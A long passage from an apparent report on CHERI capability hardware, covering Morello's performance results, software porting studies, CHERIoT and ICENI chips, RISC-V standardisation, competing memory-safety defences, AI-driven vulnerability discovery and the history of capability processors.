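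Besides widening the registers to 129 bits, Arm had to make the caches store a tag beside every 16 bytes and the connections between the cores and memory carry it. For main memory, Arm built two ways of storing tags. The first uses a reserved table with its own cache, as in the earlier prototypes, so fetching data from memory can require a second access for the tag. The second puts the tags in spare bits that server memory normally uses to correct errors. This avoids the second access but gives up error correction, which a research board can do without. Researchers can measure the overhead of the first method by running the same program both ways.

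Every read or write also needs a bounds check. The processor decompresses the bounds while it calculates the address, then compares the address with them while the memory-management unit looks up the page. The bounds check finishes slightly before the page check, so it doesn't delay the program.

*Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (Watson, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chip reached its target speed and that its cores and caches took up less than 6% more area than those of the original design. This comparison slightly favours Morello because the original design supported older 32-bit programs and Morello does not. The first CHERI prototype had needed 32% more logic. People working on proofs about Morello's instruction set found three security flaws in the design before the chip was manufactured.

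Inskip writes that the schedule left little time to optimise for speed, power or size. Four shortcuts turned out to matter:

1. **Jumps.** On CHERI a jump can change the bounds on the code that the program may run. Arm did not adapt the circuit that guesses a jump's destination to guess these bounds too, so in some cases Morello has to stop and wait for them. Short functions and calls between libraries suffer most.
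2. **Writing capabilities.** The operating system can mark a page as closed to capabilities, and revocation relies on this. Whether a write is legal then depends on the tag of the data as well as on the address. The N1 had no efficient way to handle such a rule, so Morello delays the address lookup until the data is ready.
3. **Narrow connections.** Arm did not widen the paths to memory. Writing two capabilities takes two clock cycles and two places in the store queue, where writes wait their turn. Writing two ordinary pointers takes one of each. The queue stayed the same size.
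4. **A missing instruction.** Arm processors can multiply and add in one step, which is useful for finding an element of an array. Morello has no version of this instruction for capabilities, so the compiler has to use more instructions.

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, a different defence against memory errors, needs a rule like the one in the second item, so newer Arm processors already handle one. Morello also has no protection against Spectre, a family of speculative-execution attacks, but it does prevent a program from using data, even speculatively, if the capability check on that data has failed.

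### Measured and estimated speed

Watson and colleagues tried to separate the overhead caused by these shortcuts from the overhead of capabilities themselves. They ran seven programs from SPECint 2006, a standard benchmark suite, including a file compressor, a Go player and the network simulator omnetpp. Because they wanted to alter the hardware, they used a reconfigurable version of Morello running at about 10 MHz. Even with the smaller of the useful data sets, one run took about a week.

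They compared each configuration with hybrid code on the same hardware, which is close to ordinary Arm code. The figures are averages over the seven programs:

| Hardware | Code | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Morello as shipped | pure-capability | 28.01% |
| Morello as shipped | Benchmark ABI | 14.97% |
| faster capability writes | Benchmark ABI | 7.40% |
| faster capability writes and longer store queues | Benchmark ABI | 5.70% |
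| same as previous row | ordinary code with 128-bit pointers | 1.8% to 3.0% |

Only the first row describes fully protected code on the chip that Arm distributed. A job that took 100 seconds as hybrid code would take 128 seconds as fully protected code.

The Benchmark ABI compiles programs in a way that avoids the delay at jumps. Pointers are still 128-bit capabilities, but function calls and returns use plain addresses, and the bounds on running code cover the whole program. This weakens the protection against attackers who redirect a program's execution, and Watson and colleagues warn against using the ABI in security tests. They treat it as a stand-in for a processor that can predict bounds as well as addresses. This is reasonable, though it assumes that better prediction would remove almost all of the delay.

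The last row estimates what a well-designed chip could achieve, using programs that run without protection. The compiler makes every pointer 128 bits long but uses only 64 of them, so the program takes up more memory, as it would on CHERI, while running on the older and better-tuned parts of the processor. Watson and colleagues argue that larger pointers are CHERI's main unavoidable overhead. The estimate is a range because it covers two ways of reaching global variables, one more favourable than capability code may be able to use and one less favourable.

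The estimate may be too low. The method did not enlarge return addresses or other values that the compiler saves on the stack, and many of these would double in size on CHERI. The hybrid code used for comparison also copied memory with routines that were not fully optimised, which would make CHERI look better. On the other hand, Watson and colleagues saw lower overheads when they ran the full-size data on the real chip, though they do not give the numbers. They also left out a program whose result would have favoured CHERI. It ran 30% faster with 128-bit pointers because the compiler no longer applied an optimisation that happened to slow it down.

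Many of the people who produced the estimate had designed CHERI or Morello. Their breakdown separates the improvement they measured from the part they inferred. The step from 28% to 5.7% combines hardware changes they tested with a reduction in protection, and the step from 5.7% to between 1.8% and 3.0% is a projection. None of the figures includes the sweeps that prevent use-after-free, which add more for programs that free a lot of memory.

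### Databases on real boards

The SPEC programs are small, and the people who built the chip chose and ran them. A group at the Technical University of Munich has since tested complete databases on Morello boards. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, tried to convert six of them to pure-capability code:

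| Database | Lines of C and C++ | Lines added | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LevelDB | 93,000 | 12 | 53% in memory, 48% with data on disk |
| Redis | 281,000 | 140 | 5% |
| SQLite | 404,000 | 35 | too small to measure |
| LadyBugDB | 370,000 | 55 | negligible |
| DuckDB | 986,000 | not given | ran only simple queries |
| MySQL | 4,070,000 | not given | not converted |

Meignan--Masson and colleagues summarise CHERI's overhead as 20% to 60%, but LevelDB is the only complete database in their results that falls within that range. The differences depend largely on how each program organises its data. LevelDB collects new records in a skip list, in which each record holds pointers to several later ones so that a search can jump ahead. Tested alone, the skip list ran 15% to 56% slower with capabilities. SQLite and LadyBugDB connect their records mostly with integers, which, unlike pointers,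 stay the same size on CHERI. Redis relies heavily on pointers, and both it and LevelDB used much more memory, up to 66% more. But Redis handles requests slowly enough that the extra work on each memory access adds little to the total time.

Some smaller components slowed down far more. A queue that several threads could use without locking took up to 858% longer, because each operation has to replace a capability in a single indivisible step, which Morello does slowly. The slowdown fell to 149% when more threads competed for the queue. Complete databases slowed down less than their components because they spend much of their time on other work, such as interpreting queries.

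A better chip could avoid part of the slowdown measured in Munich. The databases ran as pure-capability code, which was 28% slower in the Cambridge tests, so the delays at jumps probably slowed them. Meignan--Masson and colleagues also timed individual instructions. Morello read a capability as quickly as an ordinary integer, but it wrote pairs of capabilities at half the speed of pairs of integers, as expected from its narrow connections. LevelDB's skip list makes many such writes. Its larger pointers also take up more space in the caches, which no change to Morello's circuits would fix. The study does not show how much of the 53% comes from each cause.

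An average slowdown of 2% or 3% could therefore be right for a future chip running a mixture of programs but still be a poor guide for a database like LevelDB. SQLite and LadyBugDB, by contrast, ran at nearly full speed even on the unimproved hardware.

### Adapting software

A company considering CHERI also has to consider the work of converting its programs. The best-known figure comes from a 2021 study by Robert Watson, Ben Laurie and Alex Richardson for the firm Capabilities Limited. Grisenthwaite and colleagues report that one engineer took three months to adapt a desktop system based on KDE, a set of open-source applications. The engineer changed fewer than 1,800 of the six million lines of code, or less than 0.03%. By 2023, according to Watson and colleagues, more than 70 organisations had together adapted over 100 million lines of open-source code.

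These percentages measure how much of a program people had to edit, not how long it took to find the right lines or whether everything worked afterwards. In the database study, DuckDB and MySQL failed for reasons that a line count would not show. MySQL needs OpenSSL, an encryption library, and Meignan--Masson and colleagues had no usable pure-capability version of it. They also could not get C++ exceptions, a common way of handling errors, to work in their setup. Exception-handling code reads some of the program's instructions as data, but pure-capability code has permission to run its instructions, not to read them.

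Part of the trouble came from their choice of tools, which they built around a C library for Linux. CheriBSD had much more adapted software, with close to ten thousand packages by 2023. Even so, the difficulties suggest that a large program depends on every library it uses being ready.

The hardest programs to convert are language runtimes, such as those for Ruby, Python and JavaScript, because they manage memory themselves and often use pointers in ways the C standard does not allow. Liu, Yamazaki and Ugawa (2026) converted CRuby, the standard Ruby interpreter, and compared the problems with those found in three earlier conversions. They used an emulated CHERI-RISC-V processor, so their results show what breaks under CHERI's rules but don't include speeds on Morello.

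One problem arose in the garbage collector, which finds objects that the program no longer needs. It looks through the stack for pointers, and to find the top of the stack it takes the address of a local variable. In simplified form:

```c
VALUE top;                 // a variable at the top of the stack
VALUE *scan = &top;        // the capability covers only this variable
while (more_to_scan) {
    gc_mark(*scan);        // fails the second time round
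    scan = scan + 1;       // moves on to the next item
}
```

On an ordinary processor, `scan` is just a number and can move through the whole stack. On CHERI it inherits the bounds of `top`, so the second read raises an exception. Liu and colleagues fixed this by deriving `scan` from the stack pointer, whose bounds cover the entire stack. They point out that such a broad capability is also useful to an attacker who obtains it.

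The same garbage collector had a second fault. It cannot always tell a pointer from an integer, so it follows any value that looks like the address of an object. When an integer happens to match an address, an ordinary processor lets the collector read the object, which at worst keeps some unneeded memory in use. CHERI stops the read because the integer has no tag. JavaScriptCore, the JavaScript engine in Apple's WebKit, had shown the same problem. The most common fault, found in all four conversions, was arithmetic on a pointer stored in an integer type too small to hold a capability.

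CRuby keeps pointers, integers and other data in a single type called `VALUE`. Liu and colleagues had to widen it from 64 bits to 128, so every Ruby value takes up twice as much space, even a small number. In total they changed 464 lines, or about 0.077% of the code. The result passed 29,609 of 34,046 tests:

| Cause of failure | Tests |
|---|---|
| one test program crashed and took the rest of its tests with it | 2,931 |
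| a missing library | 818 |
| unknown | 688 |

They left out two parts of CRuby, the compiler that speeds up frequently used code and the interface for calling other languages. They also did not give each Ruby object its own bounds. A capability for one object covers the whole block of memory that CRuby obtained for many objects, so CHERI would not detect an overflow from one into its neighbour. Meignan--Masson and colleagues made a similar choice with SQLite in the database study. SQLite's allocator keeps records beside each piece of memory it hands out, and they left those records within reach of the rest of the program to avoid further changes. A program can run correctly on CHERI after a few edits and still lack some of the protection that CHERI could give it.

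### How many past flaws CHERI would have stopped

The most widely cited estimate of CHERI's benefit comes from Microsoft. In October 2020, three of its security researchers, Nicolas Joly, Saif ElSherei and Saar Amar, published an analysis of flaws from 2019, which Grisenthwaite and colleagues describe as critical vulnerabilities that had required a software update. The researchers judged that CHERI would have reliably blocked at least two-thirds of them.

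The estimate assumes that the system erases or otherwise initialises memory before handing it to a program, and revokes capabilities for memory that the program has freed. CHERI hardware does neither by itself. The first condition seems to account for a noticeable share of the total, since Microsoft attributed 12% to uninitialised memory in the figures Wang and colleagues cite.

Meignan--Masson and colleagues confirmed the need for both conditions with small test programs, each run 200 times. Capabilities stopped every overflow on the heap, on the stack and in global variables. They did not stop programs from reading uninitialised memory, and they stopped use-after-free only with revocation, which CheriBSD offers and Morello Linux does not. A company that wanted the full benefit would have to accept the time spent on revocation sweeps and erasing memory, on top of the overheads Watson and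 colleagues measured.

The 2021 desktop study reached a similar result, estimating that CHERI would have mitigated 73.8% of past vulnerabilities in the software it covered. Because both studies classified old bugs on paper, they could not account for attackers changing their methods once familiar ones stopped working. Later attacks on leaked capabilities in CheriBSD showed that attackers might do so. When Arm released the board, Watson and colleagues wrote that both estimates still needed experimental testing.

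### What Arm has said about a successor

Arm states on its web page for the programme that it has "no roadmap or plan" to include Morello technology in any current or future product or architecture. The page is undated, but most of it was probably written in early 2022, because it refers to the deliveries planned for that year as still to come.

Arm's engineers were more hopeful in 2023 but made no commitment. In a talk in March, de Grandmaison said Arm expected the successful ideas to become part of an extension to its architecture, or of CHERI. Arm's chief architect Grisenthwaite and his colleagues wrote that Arm "anticipates" offering a form of the technology in future versions of its architecture if the trials produce compelling arguments for it.

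Grisenthwaite and colleagues described two kinds of benefit that might be compelling. Customers might prefer a processor because it was substantially more secure, or compartments might speed up software that already divides itself into isolated processes. They set no figure for either. They expected compartments to demand more of programmers than memory safety does, because someone has to decide where to divide a program as well as recompile it. They considered it an open question whether the large benefits shown in small research trials would carry over to commercial software on a scale that justified building the processors.

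## Products, standards and competing defences since 2019

Arm never committed to a successor to Morello, and the companies that first tried to sell CHERI processors aimed mostly at much smaller devices. Few customers had put the technology into use by late 2026. The CHERI Alliance, which promotes CHERI, found in its survey *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* that adoption was growing but consisted mainly of evaluations, prototypes and early pilots. Software was maturing faster than hardware, and most organisations still depended on reconfigurable chips, development boards or early microcontroller designs.

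### CHERIoT

A microcontroller is a small, cheap computer on a single chip, used in electricity meters and factory machinery, for example. In 2019 a group at Microsoft began adapting ideas it had developed for the company's Azure servers to microcontrollers. A member of the resulting CHERIoT project recalls that the group also asked how far it could simplify the hardware if CHERI made other protection mechanisms unnecessary. CHERIoT therefore needs no memory-management unit.

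On a 32-bit processor, a capability is 64 bits long. The address takes up 32 bits, and the bounds, permissions and object type share the rest. The 2015 CHERI design used 24 bits for the object type alone. CHERIoT uses three bits, and software creates further types beyond those the three bits can encode.

CHERIoT's designers planned the hardware and the operating system together around compartments. A call from one compartment to another goes through a small trusted routine called the switcher:

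1. The caller jumps to the switcher through a sentry, the sealed capability that allows a jump to one address.
2. The switcher saves the caller's state on a separate stack that neither compartment can reach.
3. It clears the registers the call does not need, fills the unused part of the ordinary stack with zeros, and gives the called compartment a capability for that part only.
4. When the call ends, the switcher erases what the called compartment left on the stack and restores the caller.

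The two compartments use the same stack memory, but erasing it prevents them from finding each other's capabilities there. Guzairov and colleagues demonstrated that leak, among other weaknesses, on Morello Linux. Erasing the stack might take too long on a large computer. A microcontroller is fast for its size but short of memory, so erasing a small shared stack is more practical than giving each compartment its own, as the 2015 design did.

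Small devices also have less old software to accommodate. Most embedded programs have few outside dependencies, so CHERIoT's designers could change the operating system's structure in ways that would have broken software on a desktop computer. The project announced version 1.0 of its specification in November 2025 (CHERIoT, 2025). According to the CHERI Alliance's *CHERIoT 1.0 Specification Released*, two processor designs implement it. Ibex has three pipeline stages and starts one instruction at a time, while the faster Kudu has six stages and can start two at once.

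### Why phones were not first

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a market study that reached a similar conclusion about small devices by way of economics. DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024) assessed five markets:

| Market | Prospects | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| phones and tablets | unlikely in the near term | a few firms control the market, chips have little spare room, and a large body of software would need updating |
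| telecoms equipment | strong benefits, slow adoption | equipment is expensive and firms replace it slowly, but cheaper maintenance could repay the investment |
| embedded systems | most likely to come first | processors are simple and cheap to design, and many products carry little old software |
| defence | possible through government purchasing | the state can specify secure designs, though secrecy makes it hard to share results |
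| cars | some likelihood | long development cycles, complicated supply chains and many standards |

A phone maker would have to give CHERI chip space that could otherwise go to features customers ask for. An industrial controller may run for many years where updates are costly, so its buyer has more reason to pay for protection in advance. The study also found that those who knew of CHERI were typically technical, research and security staff, and that awareness was lower among senior managers in large companies. It counted 136 companies and roughly 875 people already working with the technology, mostly in Britain.

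### ICENI

SCI Semiconductor, a British company founded in 2022, has made the most visible progress towards selling a CHERIoT chip. Its ICENI microcontrollers use the Ibex design. According to CHERIoT's November 2025 announcement, written by someone who worked for SCI, the first chips were on their way from the factory and SCI would move to mass production in 2026. Embedded Computing Design (2026), which gave ICENI an award, reported that SCI was due to show the chips, made in Dresden, at a trade fair in March 2026.

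SCI had secured orders worth over £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million by September 2026, according to company figures reported by Tech.eu when SCI raised £5 million to increase production. These figures suggest that the state had so far been a much bigger source of income than customers buying chips. Both lead investors in the round were also managing money from a regional fund backed by the British government.

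The chips exist, but it is less clear how far SCI has got with mass production. In early April 2026 the CHERI Alliance's interim survey still called ICENI a prototype, and in November Hackett (2026) wrote in the promotional article *SCI Semiconductor* that the company "is developing" the range. None of these accounts includes an independent test of the chip's speed, power consumption or security. The award was a judgement by the publisher's editors. Tech.eu also wrongly describes ICENI as the first chip based on CHERI. Arm had shipped Morello boards four years earlier, though ICENI may be the first CHERI chip that a company made to sell.

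### Codasip and other suppliers

Codasip sells processor designs that other companies build into their chips. It had announced a commercial CHERI processor by the time of the 2024 market study, which described most other versions as "pre-market". In April 2026 it decided to concentrate on security and sell its low-end RISC-V business to an American company. Cox (2026) reports in *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business* that Codasip will offer complete CHERI chips as well as designs. His article, which draws on the company's press release, gives no sales figures or customers. The decision shows that Codasip's managers expect a market for CHERI, but a company can license a design years before anyone sells a product containing it.

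Other firms have made smaller commitments. lowRISC, a non-profit that develops open-source chips, plans to support CHERI in the next version of OpenTitan, according to the CHERI Alliance's page *AI Doesn’t Need a Kill Switch. It Needs Boundaries*. OpenTitan is a chip design that checks at startup whether a computer's software is genuine. Wind River, which had already adapted VxWorks to Morello, is now adapting it to CHERI on RISC-V. VxWorks is an operating system for equipment that has to respond within fixed times. The new work is part of a British government scheme, according to Oliver's *Wind River Joins the CHERI Alliance* (2026).

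### The RISC-V standard

A company that builds a processor to an unfinished standard risks having to change the processor later, and software developers would rather support one version of CHERI than several. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V instruction set, has been working on a common version. The original timetable, given in the *CHERI Ratification Plan*, was to freeze the technical content by June 2025 and have the technical committee approve it that August.

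In April 2025 the draft CHERI specification for RISC-V was 278 pages long, and RISC-V International's architecture committee was still reviewing all of it, according to Codasip's chief architect (Kurd 2025). That October the committee was still discussing the draft's organisation, its basic instructions and even their names with the CHERI group, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*. The name Kurd had used, RV64CH, became RV64Y.

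RISC-V International (2024) publishes the draft CHERI specification for RISC-V. A copy from May 2026 is marked "Stable", which means that anything could still change but only limited changes are expected. According to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development*, once the text is frozen, anyone may comment on it for 30 days, and then the technical committee and the board must each approve it. CHERI on RISC-V was therefore close to having a standard in 2026 but did not yet have one.

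The stable part covers bounds, permissions, tags and sentries. It also includes optional page-table support for tracking capabilities, which Cornucopia Reloaded needs for its sweeps. The instructions that let one capability authorise sealing or unsealing another remain experimental, as does support for running several operating systems on one processor, so basic memory safety is nearer to standardisation than some of the methods of building compartments.

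The draft allows more than one format for 32-bit capabilities, because a tiny controller and a larger chip need to divide the few available bits differently. It includes extensions for CHERIoT, whose developers intend version 2.0 to follow the standard, and programs written for version 1.0 should then need only recompiling. In January 2026 Richardson (2026) was working on a patch to give LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, initial support for the new instructions.

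### Government programmes and remaining obstacles

In May 2025 the British government announced that it would help turn CHERI into commercial products. DSIT's *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025) illustrates the harm memory errors can do with the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, in which a faulty security update crashed computers around the world. This is a weak example for bounds checking alone, because the update made a program inside the Windows kernel read past the end of an array, and a CHERI processor would also have stopped that program with an exception. The computers would have kept running only if the faulty component had been in a compartment and the system had been able to recover.

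DSIT then hired PA Consulting to find organisations willing to use CHERI in real equipment. Ravishankar (2026), in *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme*, describes how the firm examined seven sectors, identified 25 vulnerable subsystems and reduced these to six promising uses. It obtained 15 letters of support, which are easier to give than orders. Four projects were due to start in April 2026:

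- a device that isolates the displays of high-security computers
- a module that protects satellite positioning and timing
- a controller that adjusts electricity demand
- equipment that monitors and controls local power networks

The programme runs until March 2030 and aims to produce complete systems that work in their intended settings. Ravishankar reports that buyers commit most readily when they already have to replace equipment or meet a new regulation. Suppliers respond better when several buyers want the same thing.

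Many of the same obstacles appear in three lists drawn up in spring 2026. One is in the CHERI Alliance's interim findings, which Finney presented. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave another in a talk, *Quantifying the value of a strategic imperative* (2026). The third is in the Alliance's final assessment.

| Type of obstacle | Interim survey | NCSC | Final assessment |
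|---|---|---|---|
| hardware | too few chips, especially ones that can run Linux | availability, cost of parts | limited production of chips |
| standards | standardisation and supply chain | none listed | incomplete standards, gaps in certification |
| software | Linux support, fragmented tools | quality of tools, coverage of tests | fragmented compilers and tools |
| demand | too few examples of use | incentives, transparency | limited commercial demand |
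| people | developers' experience of the tools | none listed | shortage of skills |

Whitehouse also listed the "null hypothesis", presumably the belief that organisations can manage without CHERI.

Users had found similar software problems in a 12-month defence trial, which Faily (2025) reported on in *Biting the CHERI bullet*. According to the CHERI Alliance's *Unlocking the Future*, the 15 teams from industry and universities had trouble with immature tools and needed extra knowledge to use CHERI. Several groups are working on these problems. Musliner (2026), in *CHERI-PIT*, presents a DARPA-funded tool meant to adapt C and C++ programs automatically. Its developers aim for it to do at least 80% of the work, and eventually all of it.

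### The competing defences

**Rust** prevents most memory errors before a program runs. Every object has one owner, and the compiler rejects code that could use an object after its owner has released it:

```rust
let session = vec![0u8; 32];    // ask for 32 bytes
drop(session);                  // hand them back
println!("{}", session[0]);     // the compiler rejects this line
```

The program checks array positions while it runs and stops if one is out of range. Programmers can switch off some of the compiler's rules in sections marked `unsafe`, which they need for some low-level work and for calling C libraries. An error in such a section can still corrupt memory. The main drawback is the time programmers need to rewrite existing C and C++ code to gain the protection.

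**Arm's Memory Tagging Extension** labels each 16-byte block of memory with a four-bit number and puts a matching number in the unused upper bits of the pointer. Suppose `malloc` labels the memory for `session` with 5, and the allocator changes the label to 9 when the program frees it. A later write through `session` still carries the 5, so the processor detects the mismatch even if nothing has reused the memory. Under CHERI, such a write can succeed until a sweep revokes the pointer.

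Four bits allow only 16 labels, however, so an old pointer may match a new label by chance. The label is also an ordinary part of the pointer, so an attacker who learns the right label and can alter a pointer can forge a match. In return, pointers stay the same size, the labels take up about 3% of memory, and a new allocator can protect a program's heap without changes to its source code.

Apple introduced an improved version of memory tagging in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025, under the name Memory Integrity Enforcement. It protects the kernel and more than 70 system processes all the time, whereas earlier phones had mostly offered tagging as an option. Apple combined it with allocators that keep different types of data apart and with measures to stop attackers from discovering the tags. Apple thus chose a different hardware defence in the market that the 2024 study had considered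 least promising for CHERI.

**Fil-C**, a compiler by Filip Pizlo, provides capabilities in software, so it needs no special processor. It keeps each pointer's bounds in hidden memory that the program cannot alter, and checks every access against them. A garbage collector ensures that no pointer to a freed object gives access to a new one, and the program stops as soon as it uses the old pointer. Programs compiled with Fil-C can take up to about four times as long to run and use more memory, and every library they call must also be compiled with Fil-C.

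**Software fault isolation** confines a component, such as a photo decoder, without making it memory-safe. In one common version, the compiler turns every pointer in the decoder into a 32-bit offset and adds the starting address of a reserved region before each access. A 32-bit number cannot exceed about 4.3 billion, so even a corrupted pointer can only reach the region or an unused area beside it. A buffer overflow can still corrupt the decoder's own data. WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in browsers, works this way, and Firefox uses it to isolate some of its libraries.

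| Defence | Protection | Main costs | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI | stops access outside bounds; sweeps stop access to reused memory; can isolate components | larger pointers; 28% more time in tests on Morello, 2–3% projected for a better chip | new processor, recompiled and slightly edited code |
| Rust | prevents both kinds of error outside `unsafe` code | programmers' time | new or rewritten code |
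| memory tagging | catches many errors of both kinds, some only by chance | about 3% of memory, plus time for checks | processor with tagging, new allocator |
| Fil-C | stops both kinds of error | up to about four times the running time, more memory | recompiled program and libraries |
| software fault isolation | confines a component to its region | from a few percent to about half as much time again | recompiled component, code to pass data in and out |

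### Whether CHERI is still needed

The case against CHERI is that organisations can already buy or download the alternatives. They can write new code in Rust, run old code on processors with memory tagging, isolate risky libraries in software and use Fil-C where speed matters little. Android is the best evidence for this approach. Memory errors came to make up a much smaller share of its vulnerabilities, even though Google did not rewrite all the old code and nobody could buy a CHERI processor for an ordinary phone or server at the time.

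CHERI's supporters reply that most organisations cannot do what Google did. Ravishankar argues that patching, rewriting and safer languages do not scale to the amount of old code in critical systems. According to the 2024 market study, telecoms companies would find it less work to recompile for CHERI than to use Rust, although the study's summary gives no measurements. Watson, in slides from 2024, called Rust deployments "widely lauded but actually token". That is too sweeping given the Android figures, at least for a company with Google's resources, but it may be fair for industries whose suppliers maintain decades of C code with few programmers.

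The supporters' other main argument is that CHERI offers stronger protection. RISC-V International's draft contrasts it with defences that rely on short random numbers, which attackers might discover or guess. Guessing does not help an attacker forge a capability's tag. CHERI also works well with Rust, because it protects the C libraries that a Rust program calls and would catch some errors in `unsafe` code.

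The choice of defence depends on the device. A microcontroller running old C code has little memory for Fil-C's garbage collector, and its owner may not be able to pay for a rewrite, so CHERI has few close rivals there except keeping the software simple. On phones, Apple's tagging and Google's use of Rust have already removed part of the benefit CHERI would bring, while the costs of adopting it remain. In March 2026, Whitehouse treated the comparison as unfinished. He wanted CHERI's supporters to produce evidence that no better strategy existed at scale, quantify the returns and keep reducing the cost.

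### AI systems that find flaws

AI systems became much better at finding software flaws in 2026, and CHERI's supporters used this to argue for the technology. Tech.eu linked SCI's fundraising to fears that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could lead to a new wave of attacks. It also reported an NCSC warning that patching alone might not be enough, along with advice to adopt memory-safe technology. SCI's chief executive, Haydn Povey, said that AI was finding hundreds of critical vulnerabilities and that demand for ICENI had been "overwhelming".

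The technical part of this argument is sound. Bounds checking stops a whole class of flaws from giving an attacker control, including flaws nobody has found, while a patch removes a single flaw after someone has found it. This matters more as finding flaws becomes easier, and most for equipment that its owners can't update quickly. A browser maker can use the same AI systems to find flaws in its own software and send out corrections within days, but the owner of thousands of controllers in electricity substations may need months or years to update them.

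CHERI would not make such equipment safe from AI-assisted attacks. It does not protect against weak passwords or mistakes in a program's logic, which AI systems can also find. An attacker who has found many memory errors could still crash a controller repeatedly, so its designers would need compartments that can restart on their own. AI systems could also search for leaked capabilities and badly chosen compartment boundaries.

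AI may also weaken one of the main arguments for CHERI, the expense of rewriting old code in another language. Whitehouse listed savings over "re-languaging" among CHERI's benefits, and these would shrink if AI systems could translate C into Rust cheaply and reliably. DARPA has been funding research on such translation since 2024, as well as Musliner's tool for adapting programs to CHERI. Better automation would make both approaches cheaper, but only CHERI requires a new processor.

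There is little evidence yet that AI has changed what customers buy. Povey was promoting his own product, and the £2 million in orders is small for a chip company. The CHERI Alliance also has an interest in reporting success, but its assessment for the first quarter of 2026 still listed limited commercial demand among the main barriers. That assessment would have missed any increase in orders later in the year.

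## Why the revival took forty years

CHERI had few customers in 2026, sixteen years after the project began, but the longer delay came before it started. Forty years separate 1970, when Needham and Wilkes began planning the CAP, from 2010. Working machines give a gap of 46 years, since *The Cambridge CAP Computer* dates the CAP's service from 1976 and Arm shipped Morello in 2022. For much of that time people were still working on capabilities:

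| Period | Capability processors | Related work |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1986 | CAP, System/38, MONADS, Intel 432 | Hydra, StarOS |
| 1986–1994 | M-Machine | KeyKOS, IBM's AS/400 |
| 1994–2010 | no prominent new design | EROS, seL4, AS/400 on PowerPC |
| 2010–2022 | CHERI, Morello | Capsicum |

Abramson designed processor support for MONADS, a project at Monash University in Australia, in *Computer Hardware to Support Capability Based Addressing in a Large Virtual Memory* (1982). Hardware work continued steadily for about sixteen of the forty years, until Intel cancelled the 432. The M-Machine was the main new design in the remaining 24. The quietest period, from 1994 to 2010, lasted at most sixteen years.

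### What disappeared and what came back

The idea that returned in 2010 was also not quite the one that had left. In *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, Levy listed six ways in which capability systems had gone beyond the older descriptor machines. CHERI and IBM's current system have each kept a different selection:

| Feature of a capability | CHERI | IBM i |
|---|---|---|
| programs cannot forge it | yes | yes |
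| it carries access rights | yes | not in ordinary programs |
| it refers to the same object in every process | no | yes, though permitted uses depend on the user |
| it does not depend on the object's physical location | yes, through page tables | yes |
| programs can keep it in long-term storage | no | yes |
| it can name any kind of object | mainly memory | yes |

CHERI retains the privileged mode and separate file system that many earlier designers had hoped to abolish. De Grandmaison points out that capabilities originally controlled access to physical memory, whereas CHERI capabilities control access within a program's virtual address space. CHERI's nearest ancestor is the guarded pointer of 1994.

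General-purpose processors whose pointers carry their own rights disappeared, but other parts of the idea stayed in use. IBM has sold machines with tagged pointers since 1980, and Unix file descriptors are close to capabilities. An explanation of the delay should account for why work on general-purpose capability processors largely stopped in the 1980s, why it resumed in 2010 and not in 1995, and why IBM's System/38 survived.

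### Hardware cost

De Grandmaison gives the usual explanation, that designers set capabilities aside because managing memory with segments and pages was "way easier and cheaper to implement back then". This explanation fits the CAP, with its four extra memory references, and the 432, whose main processor filled two chips.

That explanation does not fit the System/38, which had tags in 1978 and sold commercially. Levy noted that several descriptor machines had used tags even earlier, when memory was scarce. In 1994 Carter and colleagues proposed guarded pointers, which also removed the object tables and needed an estimated 1.5% more memory. If the tables had been the main obstacle, chip makers should have taken an interest then, but no mainstream processor adopted the design. This evidence is imperfect, because guarded pointers rounded every object's size up to a power of two and Carter's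 group published no running times.

The order of events also doesn't fit this explanation. CHERI's first capabilities were 256 bits long, which de Grandmaison says Arm considered far too large to deploy. The 128-bit format came years after the project started, so it could not have prompted the revival. Some of the overhead also remains, since CHERI's larger pointers still take up more cache space.

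### Designs that failed by themselves

The Chicago project ran out of money before anyone could use its machine, and the 432 was slow and reached customers late. Levy called the 432 and the System/38 "surely among the most complex in existence". He warned that a badly designed hardware mechanism wastes resources permanently, because engineers cannot easily change it.

Complexity is a good explanation for the failure of Intel's 432, the most ambitious attempt to sell capabilities in a microprocessor. But Levy considered the System/38 similarly complex, and it survived. The simpler System 250 and CAP both worked, yet neither led to a processor for the wider market. Other companies may have taken the 432's failure as evidence against capabilities in general, although Colwell's group had traced much of its slowness to other faults. Only those companies' planning records could show whether they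 did.

Woodruff and colleagues avoided Intel's mistake in CHERI by requiring every new instruction to finish in a single clock cycle and leaving memory allocation and object types to software. A simple design was probably necessary for the revival, but it was not sufficient, because the M-Machine also had simple pointers and did not start one.

### Existing C and Unix software

Semiconductor Engineering's *Capabilities In CAP, CHERI, And Morello* contrasts CHERI, which extends existing hardware, compilers and operating systems, with the CAP, which needed its own. The difference mattered more as C and Unix spread. A new RISC processor could run Unix and its programs once they were recompiled, but a capability processor could not, because many of the programs treated pointers as integers.

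This better explains why the 432 had no successors than why it failed. Intel had aimed the chip at new programs in Ada, and the performance studies attributed its slowness to its compiler and hardware.

The System/38 provides the best evidence. Its first customers wrote in COBOL and RPG III, which gave programmers little reason to build a pointer from a number. Its intermediate language also let IBM replace the processor without giving up tagged pointers. Capabilities thus lasted in the one commercial line that did not depend on C. The comparison with Intel is imperfect, since IBM also had a working product and customers who stayed with it.

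Work on capability hardware restarted in 2010 even though the world depended on C far more than it had in 1986. Unlike earlier designs, CHERI could accommodate existing C programs, first through hybrid code and later also through the separate address field.

The large quantity of old code that had kept capabilities out had also become the main reason for wanting them. *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) describes several billion lines of existing C and C++ code. It cites an industry estimate that rewriting one billion lines would cost about $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. If the cost is anything near that, a processor that protects existing code after recompilation is worth a lot.

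### Demand before networked attacks

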